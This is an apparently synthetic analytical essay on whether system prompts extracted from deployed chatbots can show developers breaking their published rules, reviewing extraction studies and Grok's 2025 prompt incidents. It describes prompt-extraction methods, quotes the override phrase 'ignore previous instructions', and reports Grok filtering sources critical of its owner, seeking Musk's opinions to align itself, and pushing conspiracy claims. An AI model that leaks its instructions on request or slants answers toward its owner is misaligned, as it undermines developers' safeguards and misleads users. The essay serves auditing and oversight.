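# Extracted system prompts as evidence on whether chatbots follow their developers' published rules

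## Hidden instructions, published rules and what an audit must establish

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before a chatbot's conversation with a user, who normally cannot see them. It may give the chatbot a name and today's date, list the tools it can use, and explain how to handle questions about elections. Developers also publish rules for how their chatbots should behave. A few have issued a model spec, a document that describes intended behaviour at length, and others rely on usage policies or promises in blog posts. The hidden instructions ought to be consistent with these published rules.

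Outsiders can look for inconsistencies by extraction, which means getting a deployed chatbot to output its system prompt, then called an extracted prompt, through ordinary use. The best-known early case dates from February 2023, when users got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to output a list of rules that called the chatbot "Sydney". Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine. One rule told the chatbot to keep that alias secret, according to The Verge's *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025). Extraction has since become a popular pastime. Trendshift, a site that tracks software repositories, lists one public collection with text from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, which tens of thousands of GitHub users have starred.

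The Sydney rules are unusually easy to use as evidence because Microsoft confirmed them. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), most developers keep their prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to refuse requests for them. Developers can have good reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting proprietary methods or making safeguards harder to get around. But it leaves auditors with extracted text that nobody who knows the original will confirm.

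### What shapes an answer, and what an extraction can reach

A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and on the context, which is all the text the model is processing at that moment. The context includes the system prompt, the conversation so far, and anything else the product has added. A model can repeat text from its context, so an extraction can in principle recover any of it. Software that runs around the model may leave no text in the context, so an extraction may not reveal it.

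| Part of a deployed chatbot | What it does | Can an extraction reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Fix general knowledge, habits and refusals | Not as a document, unless the model memorised one |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions for the whole conversation | Yes; this is the usual target |
| Tool descriptions | Tell the model what it can call, such as web search, and how | Yes, though the user may have to ask for them separately |
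| Text inserted during a conversation | Adds search results, files or reminders | Sometimes, and only in chats where the insertion happens |
| User memory and custom instructions | Carry one user's facts and preferences between chats | Yes, and a reader can mistake them for the developer's text |
| Filters | Block or replace requests and answers from outside the model | No |
| Routing between models | Picks which model, and so perhaps which prompt, handles a request | No; it may show up only as unexplained differences between extractions |

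A partial extraction can miss tool descriptions, for example. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out in April 2026 that Anthropic's published prompts for its Claude chatbot leave out these descriptions. He got a list by asking Claude for an exact copy.

The entry on weights has one exception. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies, describes a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) that Richard Weiss extracted from Claude 4.5 Opus. Anthropic, which had used the document in training, confirmed that it was authentic. The model could reproduce much of it from its weights. Someone who mistook the text for a system prompt would have been right that it came from Anthropic but wrong about how it reached the model.

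The system prompt gets most of the attention because of its rank. Neumann and colleagues describe an order of authority in which the developer's system message comes first, the user's message second, and text returned by a tool, such as a web page, last. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the model should disregard them. Developers train models to follow this ranking. The result is a strong tendency, but a line in the system prompt can still fail to change what the model does.

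### System prompts and model specs

System prompts and model specs both describe how a chatbot should behave, but the governance researcher Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, distinguishes them by content and reader. A system prompt usually contains operational details unrelated to values, such as which tools are available, and the model receives it as input. A model spec is usually written for human readers, and the model may not have access to it while answering.

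OpenAI's Model Spec, at roughly 28,000 words, fits that description. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI names humans as the spec's primary audience and stresses that it describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement. Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's Constitution, is a partial exception because its primary audience is Claude itself, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic uses it in training.

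Few companies publish either kind of document. The Future of Life Institute examined nine developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic published both system prompts and a spec. OpenAI published a spec but no system prompts for its deployed models, while xAI, the maker of Grok, published system prompts but no spec. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published neither, though Meta has committed to releasing a spec and reporting how well its models adhere to it.

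Even the two companies that disclose prompts disclose less than that count suggests. By November 2026 Anthropic's *System prompts* page covered one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. The page omits the versions used in other chats, and the published prompts don't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies build on Claude. In April, Willison (2026) was already calling Anthropic the only major lab to publish prompts for its chat products. The apparent conflict with the Institute's finding on xAI is a matter of timing. In September 2026 the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, the name under which xAI now keeps its code, showed no update to the Grok prompts since 18 November 2025. A ten-month-old archive is a useful historical record but poor evidence of what Grok's users get today.

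### Four questions and an invented case

An extracted prompt supports a claim that a developer broke its published rules only if an audit establishes four things. The system must have received the text (authenticity). The audit must show which users, products and dates the text applied to, and whether it is complete (coverage). The instruction must change what the system does (effect). The instruction, or the behaviour it causes, must contradict a published rule (conflict).

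Suppose that a developer called Alder promises that its assistant "will not favour any political party". A user then posts a screenshot of what looks like Alder's system prompt, including the line "When users ask about tax, present the Harbour Party's plan as the responsible one." Many readers conclude that Alder lied. They may be right, but a lot has to be true for that conclusion to hold.

The screenshot could be a forgery, or the model could have made the line up, since models asked for their system prompt sometimes produce plausible instructions that nobody wrote. The line could also be real text in the model's context that came from the user's custom instructions or a web page the assistant had just opened, rather than from Alder. An auditor could settle the matter by comparing the line with the true prompt text, obtained from Alder or from source code. Without that text, an auditor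 should at least want strangers on fresh accounts, with memory switched off, to obtain the same line. Their agreement would make a forgery unlikely, but it would not rule out an invention that the model produces repeatedly.

Even if the line is genuine, an audit must establish where and when it was in force. Alder may have served it to every user for a year, or to a small test group for an afternoon. It may also belong to a different product from the one the promise covered. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, found such a difference on the same subject between two official prompts for Grok 4. The chat version includes an instruction to take a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on certain political questions, while the API version does not. Dates matter as much, since xAI changed the prompt for one Grok feature several times within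 a single week in July 2025, as Neumann and colleagues document. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, it is also unclear who wrote the system prompt, because the hosting service or the user can set it, as the Future of Life Institute noted in its 2025 index. If the assistant in the screenshot ran on Alder's model but on somebody else's server, the line may come from a company that made no promise.

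Coverage also includes whether the extracted prompt is complete, because a missing sentence can reverse the meaning of a line. The next sentence in Alder's prompt might read "Do this only when the user asks for Harbour's own case, and do the same for every other party." An extraction that stopped one sentence early would make an even-handed debating exercise look like bias.

An audit must also establish whether the line changes the model's answers. The line could have no effect because training gave the model a strong tendency towards balance, or because a later instruction cancels it. To find out, a tester would put the same questions to the same model with and without the line, ask about each party in matching words, and compare many answers, since they vary from one run to the next. If the answers lean towards Harbour in both conditions, the assistant still fails to be neutral, but the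 line is not the cause and deleting it would not fix the problem.

Whether this conflicts with the promise depends on the promise's wording. "Will not favour any political party" is a claim about answers, so only a measurable lean in the answers would break it. If Alder had promised never to instruct its assistant to favour a party, the line alone would break the promise, whatever its effect on the answers. OpenAI has made this second kind of promise. It says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity". An extracted prompt is direct evidence on whether it has kept that commitment, but the word "intentionally" leaves some room for dispute. An employee who adds a partisan line without permission breaks the company's rules, and it is arguable whether the company has then broken its promise. Who wrote the line also matters.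 OpenAI lets developers who build on its models steer an assistant's point of view within safety limits, so a line that would violate the commitment in ChatGPT could be legitimate in a campaign assistant that a political party built for itself.

Imperfect training is a much weaker excuse for a system prompt that contradicts a developer's published rules than for a model that breaks them. OpenAI writes its spec to be zero to three months ahead of current models, and it says those models fall short because training lags behind new versions of the spec and generalises in unintended ways, among other reasons. A model that breaks the spec may therefore show only that its training is unfinished. But a developer can remove a sentence from the system prompt without retraining the model, so slow training cannot explain why a contradictory instruction stays there, although carelessness might.

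Doubts at each step compound quickly, as some made-up figures illustrate. An auditor is 90% confident that Alder's line is authentic. Assuming each earlier point holds, she is 80% confident that the line was in force where the promise applies, 70% confident that it shifts the answers, and 90% confident that the shift is of a kind the promise rules out. Her confidence that the line broke the promise should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45%. Work on the weakest factor would help most, which here means testing the model rather than collecting more screenshots. For a promise about instructions, the 70% drops out and the result is about 65%.

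### Why a clean prompt proves little

Now suppose that the extracted prompt contains nothing partisan. Alder's supporters might post it as proof of good faith, but it would be much weaker evidence for them than the damaging line was for the other side. A single counterexample breaks a promise that something will never happen, so one authentic instruction that contradicts the promise and was in force where it applies can count against the developer, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. The clean text rules out only one source of bias, in one version of the prompt, on one day. Political bias could still come from the weights, a tool description, a filter that blocks criticism of one party, or a prompt variant, which is a different version of the prompt that Alder serves to other accounts, countries or apps, or on other dates.

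In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching for the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering some questions about its own views. xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. If that is right, no line in the prompt asked for the search, and a reader checking the prompt for political bias would have passed it. To fix the problem, xAI added a line telling the model to rely on its own independent analysis. The explanation is the company's own, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible and not specific to Grok.

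Prompts that developers publish themselves have a similar weakness. In the same month, xAI blamed a particular instruction for a run of antisemitic posts by Grok, and Willison found that the instruction did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Neumann and colleagues show that the archive did contain a related line, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, and that xAI deleted it on 9 July. But anyone relying on the archive alone would have missed the instruction that xAI blamed.

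If many complete extractions, taken from different accounts and countries over several months, contain no partisan instruction, a secret instruction becomes a less likely explanation for a partisan answer. This finding is narrow, and it takes far more work to establish than the presence of a single damaging line.

### Behavioural and process evidence

Chan sorts the evidence on whether a model follows its spec into two kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from observing what the model does, by using it or reading evaluation results and incident reports. Process evidence comes from understanding the procedures a developer follows, such as how it tests a model before release or who has to approve a change to the system prompt.

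Chan finds gaps in both. On the behavioural side, some violations are hard to notice. For example, a user may never realise that a chatbot has manipulated them. Evaluations can miss patterns of real use such as extremely long chats, and many behaviours in a spec have no clearly corresponding evaluation, although researchers have begun to build adherence tests for whole specs. An isolated incident can also look just like a symptom of a systemic problem. On the process side, outsiders depend on what developers choose to write down. He cites xAI's risk management framework of August 2025, which described no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt, a month after the company had blamed such a change for Grok's antisemitic posts.

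Extracted prompts have features of both categories. Their content is process evidence, because the system prompt is one way a developer steers its product, and Chan lists disclosing it among the processes a developer could report. But the text is obtained behaviourally, as model output, and can contain the same kinds of errors as any other output. An extracted prompt is therefore a less reliable account of the developer's process than an honest disclosure would be, and on its own it reveals little about how the system behaves with users. Its advantage is independence from the developer. Nearly all other process evidence comes from the company under examination, which decides what to release and when, and has good reason to leave out an embarrassing instruction.

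That makes extracted text most useful as a check on official text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving regulators their system prompts, and Chan suggests that regulators compare these with prompts extracted by third parties. A large inconsistency would be a reason to suspect that the company no longer uses the prompt it submitted, or never did. He adds that the extracted text may itself be unreliable, so regulators would need to question the company about a mismatch before accusing it.

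## How accurate extraction is when the original text is known

An auditor can test an extraction method on a system whose prompt she already has. That text, called a known original, may come from the developer, from source code, or from the auditor herself. Researchers rarely have one for a deployed chatbot, so they instead repeat the extraction and check whether the results agree.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, reasoned that a model that makes up its instructions should make up different ones each time, so extractions that match are less likely to be inventions. They gave 11 models prompts they had chosen, and trained another model to estimate, from the agreement among extractions, how much of the real prompt each extraction contained. For most of the models, when that estimate was 90% or higher, the extraction contained nearly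 all of the prompt more than nine times in ten. This shows that agreement can separate good copies from bad ones, but every system in the experiment had a prompt, so the result doesn't show what happens when there is none. A model without a prompt may produce a confabulated prompt, a set of plausible instructions that it invents, and it might well invent the same ones twice.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, applied the idea to commercial models using JustAsk, an automated agent that questions a model until it has an account of the model's instructions. They ran it in January 2026 on 41 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The June revision of their paper reports success on all 41, but the significance of that result depends on how they defined success.

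### The consistency score

JustAsk converts each extraction into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when the texts have less in common. The agent compares two extractions obtained by the same approach (self-consistency) and two obtained by different approaches (cross-skill consistency). The average of the two results is the consistency score. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, self-consistency was 0.891 and cross-skill consistency was 0.856, so the score was 0.874.

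Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if it scored at least 0.7, a threshold they picked after looking at how the scores were distributed. All 41 models passed, the lowest being ByteDance's UI-TARS at 0.715. A threshold of 0.75 would have passed 90.2% of the models, and one of 0.85 only 46.3%. Because no model failed, the results don't show that the threshold can reject invented prompts. To show that, the researchers would have needed scores from models that definitely had no prompt, and a threshold that those models failed.

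Their worked example suggests that such models might pass. It compares two answers from an unnamed "Model X". In one, the model names the company that made it, lists helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as its principles, and declines harmful requests. The other makes the same points in different words, and the similarity between the two is 0.891. Almost any commercial assistant could give either answer, with or without a system prompt.

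The scores themselves are also in some doubt. According to the caption of the full results table, the researchers recorded self-consistency for two models and cross-skill consistency for 32, yet the table gives both figures for all 41. The log for MiniMax M2.1 shows a single extraction with no further validation, which cannot produce a self-consistency score, but the table lists one of 0.747. The caption may be left over from an earlier draft. Until this is resolved, auditors shouldn't treat the scores as accurate to three decimal places.

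### Checks against known originals

For a few systems, Zheng and colleagues could compare an extraction with the real text. Grok 4.1 Fast is the clearest case among the 41 models because xAI had published its prompt. The extraction had a similarity of 0.89 to the official text and included details that a model would be unlikely to guess, such as the tags around the policy section and instructions about a particular subscription. Two coding assistants outside the 41, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, have public source code that contains their prompts. JustAsk scored 0.872 on Gemini CLI and 0.671 on Codex CLI. For one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the extraction had a similarity of 0.94 to text that other people had recovered by reverse-engineering the software.

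These checks are good evidence that extraction can recover the substance of a real prompt, but accuracy varies a lot between products. Three of the four are coding tools with long, detailed instructions, and only Grok's result is directly relevant to the 41-model survey.

The researchers also planted prompts in four leading models and tried to extract them. When the models were not told to keep the prompt secret, the average similarity between the extracted and planted text was 0.719. This score probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the planted prompts consisted largely of the names, principles and refused requests that JustAsk had already extracted from the same models. A model could have ignored the planted text, described itself as usual and still scored well.

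An earlier design hid secrets such as access keys in the prompts, which would have made the test harder to pass by guessing. The researchers dropped it because the secrets proved "impractical to extract" and, they fairly noted, rarely occur in real prompts. But models may withhold anything that looks like a password, so the failure to extract these secrets doesn't show that the rest of the extracted text was guessed. An arbitrary but harmless detail, such as an invented office address, would have made a better test.

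Another experiment, on six models with planted prompts, produced average similarities from 0.52 for Mistral Large to 0.92 for Llama 4 Scout. Each figure comes from the best of several attempts, which the researchers chose by comparing the attempts with the original. An auditor in the field does not have the original, so cannot choose the best attempt this way.

Zheng and colleagues also graded how closely the recovered text resembled a prompt, and these grades are more informative than the 100% success rate. Only Grok's prompt, 2% of the recoveries, was recovered verbatim. Another 29% were detailed paraphrases with specific rules and priorities. The remaining 68% were weak paraphrases that gave a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "full or near-complete system prompt recovery". Verbatim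 text could support a claim about what a developer wrote, and a detailed paraphrase could help an auditor decide where to look, but a weak paraphrase is of little use for either.

### Does agreement show accuracy?

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, and use it to justify relying on consistency when no original is available. This looks like strong support, since a correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly.

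However, they measured this correlation over the course of multi-turn conversations. As a conversation goes on, the model discloses more and its answers vary less, so accuracy and consistency both tend to rise. This can make the two correlate strongly within a conversation, but it doesn't show what an auditor needs to know, which is whether the more consistent of the finished extractions from different systems are also the more accurate ones.

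A high correlation also doesn't measure the gap between consistency and accuracy. If consistency were always 0.25 above accuracy, the correlation would be perfect, but every consistency score would still overstate accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a consistency of 0.874 in the survey, but in the planted-prompt experiment the similarity between its extraction and the original was only 0.600. The other three models in that experiment also have counterparts in the survey.

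| Model | Consistency in the survey | Similarity to a planted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version in the survey) | 0.828 | 0.783 |

Across these four rows the correlation is almost exactly zero. Leaving Grok aside, the more consistent a model was, the less accurate its extraction. The comparison is limited because it covers only four models, one of them in two versions, and the two columns come from different prompts and sessions. The gap of 0.27 for Claude is therefore not a measured error of its consistency score. Still, the table does not support using the score to rank systems by accuracy. A proper test would compute both figures for the same extractions, across many models with planted prompts. Zheng and colleagues state in their list of limitations that the score measures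 agreement across attempts rather than accuracy.

Answers can get a passing score even when they contradict each other. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on how JustAsk asked, so at least two of its answers were wrong. It still passed, with a score of 0.770, because the rest of its self-description hardly changed.

Repeated extractions can agree even when the model has invented the prompt, because it draws on the same training every time. That training includes a great deal of text about how AI assistants behave, so a model asked for its instructions may give much the same answer each time, even if the wording differs. *Just Ask* also points out that the extracted texts have the structure of real production prompts, with explicit statements of priority in 91% of them. This evidence has the same weakness, because a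 model that has learned what system prompts look like would give an invented one that structure too.

### Was there a prompt to extract?

JustAsk reached its targets through OpenRouter, an aggregator that offers many companies' models through a single API. Callers who use a model this way normally supply the system prompt themselves. Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to its API, so a request sent to Claude Opus 4.5 without a system prompt may have contained no instructions from Anthropic.

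Claude's answers fit that explanation. In one attempt it described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document, and elsewhere it questioned whether its introspection was reliable. Zheng and colleagues treated such answers as partial results and kept trying until they got what they counted as a success. The denial may have been true, but models also deny having prompts that they do have.

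The same doubt applies to the 29 models that were open-weight or community fine-tunes (versions that third parties had trained further). Any hidden instructions for these models would depend on the hosting service or on a default in the model's software. Some models surely did have hidden instructions from their developers. Perplexity's Sonar, a search product, probably comes with instructions about searching. Chan's comparison of the two Grok prompts showed that xAI has an official prompt for the API version of Grok 4, so it makes sense that the only prompt recovered word for word came from a Grok model.

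Zheng and colleagues suggest that paraphrase was so common because developers train models to describe their behaviour rather than quote their instructions. It would be explained equally well if the models had no system prompt to quote. They also report that 96% of the extracted prompts mention avoiding harm and 91% name helpfulness as a goal, which they take as a sign that developers across the industry write the same principles into their prompts. If many of the models had no prompt, those percentages instead describe how companies have trained their models to talk about themselves.

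The clearest sign of invention is that 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI". Six of the 11 never named the right developer. Baidu has no reason to write a system prompt that misstates who made its model, so this text almost certainly came from the weights. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to training data that contained other models' output. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists misnaming one's creator among several forms of identity confusion. Another is pointing users to a different company's documentation, which the paper traces to training data that mentions popular services.

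The 26.8% figure is best understood as the minimum share of models that invented something. At least 11 models did so on a point that anyone can check, and all 11 passed the consistency test. The figure does not measure how much of the extracted text is false, and it does not show that the other 73.2% of models gave genuine prompts, because a model can also learn its maker's correct name in training. Auditors are usually interested in lines that nobody outside the company can check.

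### The missing "not"

Even a real prompt and a good extraction can leave an auditor with the wrong answer. Suppose that the prompt of Alder, the invented developer that promised not to favour any party, contains the first of these sentences and an extraction returns the second:

- The assistant must not recommend the Harbour Party's tax plan.
- The assistant must recommend the Harbour Party's tax plan.

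The first sentence is consistent with Alder's promise and the second looks like proof that Alder broke it. A person sees the difference at once, but the two sentences may have nearly the same embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that embedding methods learn what words mean from the words around them, so a sentence and its negation get very similar embeddings. Most general-purpose embeddings fail a simple negation test described in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), in which one pair of sentences should score much higher than another. Hedges cause similar trouble, which matters because an auditor may care a great deal whether an instruction used "may" or "must".

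This problem is worse for long texts, and JustAsk compares whole prompts, which can run to thousands of words in production. Even if an embedding model handled negation perfectly in short sentences, one altered word among thousands might barely change the similarity score. A similarity of 0.89 therefore doesn't show whether the sentence that decides an audit was extracted correctly. The auditor can check that only if she has the original and compares the sentence with it word by word.

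Measures that count shared words have a cruder version of the same problem. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction telling an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A false version that tells the agent to refuse each step scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, while a faithful version in a different format scores 27.

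### Matching text and matching behaviour

Li and colleagues respond by distinguishing fidelity, which is the similarity between the original prompt and the extracted one, from functionality, which is the similarity between the answers a model gives under each. To measure functionality, a tester gives one copy of the model the original prompt and another the extracted prompt, sends both the same requests and compares the answers.

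One study tested several extraction methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 150 prompts, from short personas of about 100 tokens to real prompts of more than 4,000. It measured sentence similarity and, as a stricter test, the share of the original's important terms that the extraction recovered, such as the names of tools and constraints. The researchers' own method did best on both measures, but it averaged 75% on similarity and only 31% on important terms. When they added an instruction not to reveal the prompt, the method's similarity score fell from 81% to 73%, while the share of important terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. An extraction can evidently be very similar to the original and still miss most of its specifics.

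Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. On one of them, an older method reached 74% similarity without recovering any important terms. This makes 0.7 look like a low threshold. However, their similarity scores come from a different embedding model, so the result doesn't prove that a JustAsk extraction could score 0.74 and still miss every important term.

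The stricter measure also has a flaw, because it counts what an extraction recovers but doesn't penalize what it adds. One original prompt described a warehouse stock-control bot that could check stock, reorder it and predict demand. The extracted version scored 100% because it included all of the important terms, but it also gave the bot duties that were not in the original, such as quality control and regulatory compliance. The main measure that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023, the share of the true prompt's tokens that appear in the extraction, has the same flaw. This may be acceptable to an attacker who wants to copy a product, but an auditor might accuse a company on the basis of one sentence, so an invented instruction is a bigger problem for the auditor than a missing one.

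The six agents wrote similar internal text under the extracted prompts and the originals. But with most of the older extraction methods, their actions, such as which button to press, hardly matched, so similar wording is poor evidence of similar behaviour.

Two prompts could produce the same answers to a thousand ordinary questions but different answers when a user asks about tax. A functional match between an extracted prompt and the original therefore can't establish whether a developer kept a promise about its instructions, because that depends on their wording.

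### Prompts from 219 websites

When a study has no originals, its definition of success can be very loose. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, obtained what appeared to be system prompts from 219 of 300 chatbots on public websites. They exploited a security flaw in a chatbot plugin, since fixed by its maker, rather than extracting the prompts through ordinary use. A plain request worked on only 1% of the sites.

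A chatbot counted as a success if its response contained at least three sentences that looked like part of a system prompt, such as commands in the second person or rules of behaviour. A prompt that the chatbot had made up would easily pass this test, because it would contain the same kinds of sentences.

The researchers could also compare the recovered texts with template prompts that the plugin's maker offers its customers. Of the recovered texts, 76% contained more than 80% of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. This is much better evidence than repeated agreement, because the templates come from outside the chatbots, and so many chatbots are unlikely to have invented the same text independently. The check is weakest for text that website owners wrote themselves, such as an instruction to ask visitors for contact details, because there is no template to compare it with. An audit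 of a particular website would probably depend on those additions.

### How much a recovered line proves

An example with illustrative numbers shows why the rate of invention matters so much. Suppose that, before any extraction, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder's prompt contains the line in favour of the Harbour Party. If it does, an extraction will recover the line 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the model will produce the line anyway 5% of the time, which is the false-recovery rate.

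In 1,000 such cases, 100 prompts would contain the line, and extraction would recover it from 80 of them. Extraction would also produce the line in 45 of the 900 cases where the prompt did not contain it. Of these 125 recoveries, 80 would be genuine, so the auditor who sees the line should be 64% confident that it is real. If the false-recovery rate were 40%, there would be 360 false recoveries and the same 80 genuine ones, and her confidence should be only 18%. In general, the probability that a recovered line is real is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the prior probability that the prompt contains the line, *r* is the true-recovery rate and *f* is the false-recovery rate.

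A rate of 40% would be surprising for a line as odd as Alder's, unless the user had suggested the idea by asking about the Harbour Party. It would be less surprising for a bland line, such as an instruction not to take sides in politics, which many models could produce from training alone. The rate depends on the line and the question as well as the model. The consistency scores in *Just Ask* don't measure it, so an auditor would have to estimate it with control runs on a copy of the model whose prompt is known to lack the line.

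Repeating the extraction is a poor substitute for that work, because attempts on one model are not independent. A model that invented a line once will probably invent it again. Suppose that after each success a real line reappears 95% of the time and an invented one 90% of the time. Each repeat then favours the real line by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and ten recoveries in a row raise her confidence from 18% to about 27%. If every attempt were independent, ten in a row would raise it to 99%, even with a false-recovery rate of 40%.

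Having other users repeat the extraction doesn't help much if they all question the same model, because it could give each of them the same invented text. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model.

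## Grok in 2025: hidden instructions, stated aims and an incomplete public record

Elon Musk's company xAI has several times confirmed changes to the hidden instructions of its chatbot, Grok, providing evidence from outside the model. People use Grok on its own website or on X, the social network Musk also owns, where it replies publicly to posts that include "@grok". In February, May and July 2025, Grok behaved in ways that xAI disowned, and each time the company blamed an addition to the instructions.

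xAI's published rules are harder to pin down. Without a model spec, an auditor has to work from slogans and promises. Musk had said that Grok was designed to be "maximally truth-seeking", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. A slogan like that doesn't settle borderline cases, but some instructions would violate it on any reading.

### February: sources to ignore

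Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025. Six days later, an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted a screenshot of its prompt's instructions for search results. The Latin Times reported that they included the line "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Other users found the instruction in Grok's chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before its answer, which they could read by switching on a "Think" setting. According to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025), the notes referred to an explicit instruction not to mention Trump or Musk. That would be a stricter rule than the one in the screenshot, which only filtered sources, so quoting the notes as the prompt would have overstated the case against xAI.

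Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. Fortune (2025) reported that he blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and edited the prompt without asking anyone, and that he wrote that xAI undid the edit once users pointed it out. He also denied that Musk was involved.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index and its *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) both wrongly date the incident to February 2024. The index cites the Fortune article of 24 February 2025, which was published a week after Grok 3's release.

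Babuschkin's confirmation leaves little doubt that the line was authentic. It applied to searches by Grok 3 and could have been in force on that model for no more than six days.

The evidence that the instruction changed Grok's answers is weaker. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok revealed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, perhaps because it could draw on its training as well as on its sources. TechCrunch reproduced the censored behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. When Euronews asked after the instruction had been removed, Grok named Musk without hedging. These results are consistent with the instruction having made Grok less likely to name either man outright, but they come from a handful of chats. By the time Euronews asked, many articles about Musk, Grok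 and misinformation had also appeared online, which could have changed Grok's search results.

By April, Grok's answers had changed again. In tests, it no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt was the same, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The outlet suspected further training or some other control outside the prompt. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the change. When someone called for more transparency about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

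The instruction clearly conflicted with xAI's stated aim of seeking the truth, because it made the chatbot ignore sources that criticised its owner. Babuschkin called the change "obviously not in line with our values", as Reason (2025) quoted him. His account of an employee acting alone is plausible, and xAI did little to hide the line, but users got filtered answers regardless of who wrote it. His explanation is relevant to judging xAI's intentions and its internal controls, which had let one person make the change.

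### May: an unauthorised edit

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. The Decoder credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with documenting the pattern first, and reports that CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it independently.

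Two days later xAI announced that somebody had modified the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, violating the company's internal guidelines and core values. xAI restored the previous version and promised to publish all of Grok's system prompts on GitHub, introduce stricter reviews so that no employee could change a prompt alone, and have a team monitor Grok around the clock.

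This statement confirms that the prompt was changed but does not give the new wording. Several of Grok's replies claimed that its creators had told it to treat white genocide as real. A longer text, shared by the scholar Zeynep Tufekci, looked like the whole temporary prompt and included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". The Decoder labelled it as the prompt "according to Grok". The text may be accurate, but asking a chatbot why it keeps mentioning South Africa can lead it to invent an instruction that would explain its behaviour, and Grok could also have picked up other people's theories from the posts it was reading on X. There is therefore good evidence that the prompt was changed, but the authenticity of any particular sentence is doubtful.

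The evidence that a prompt change affected Grok's replies is much stronger than in February, even without a controlled test. The replies began suddenly and appeared under questions unrelated to South Africa, and several newsrooms saw them. xAI's admission is also more credible because it was embarrassing. The company had blamed an employee acting alone in February, and three months later it had to report that somebody had done the same thing again.

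It is less clear how much else the edit caused. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed that answer to the same edit, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI's official instructions are another possible explanation. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the prompts xAI published after the incident told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical". Still, by 21 May Grok was using mainstream academic sources on both subjects. If that instruction was still in force by then, it wasn't enough on its own to produce Holocaust denial, which favours xAI's account.

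### July: a line missing from the archive

PolitiFact reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's public prompts on GitHub: one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and one not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Users could read the change there without having to extract the prompt, and by the morning of 8 July they were citing it as evidence of a rightward tilt, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

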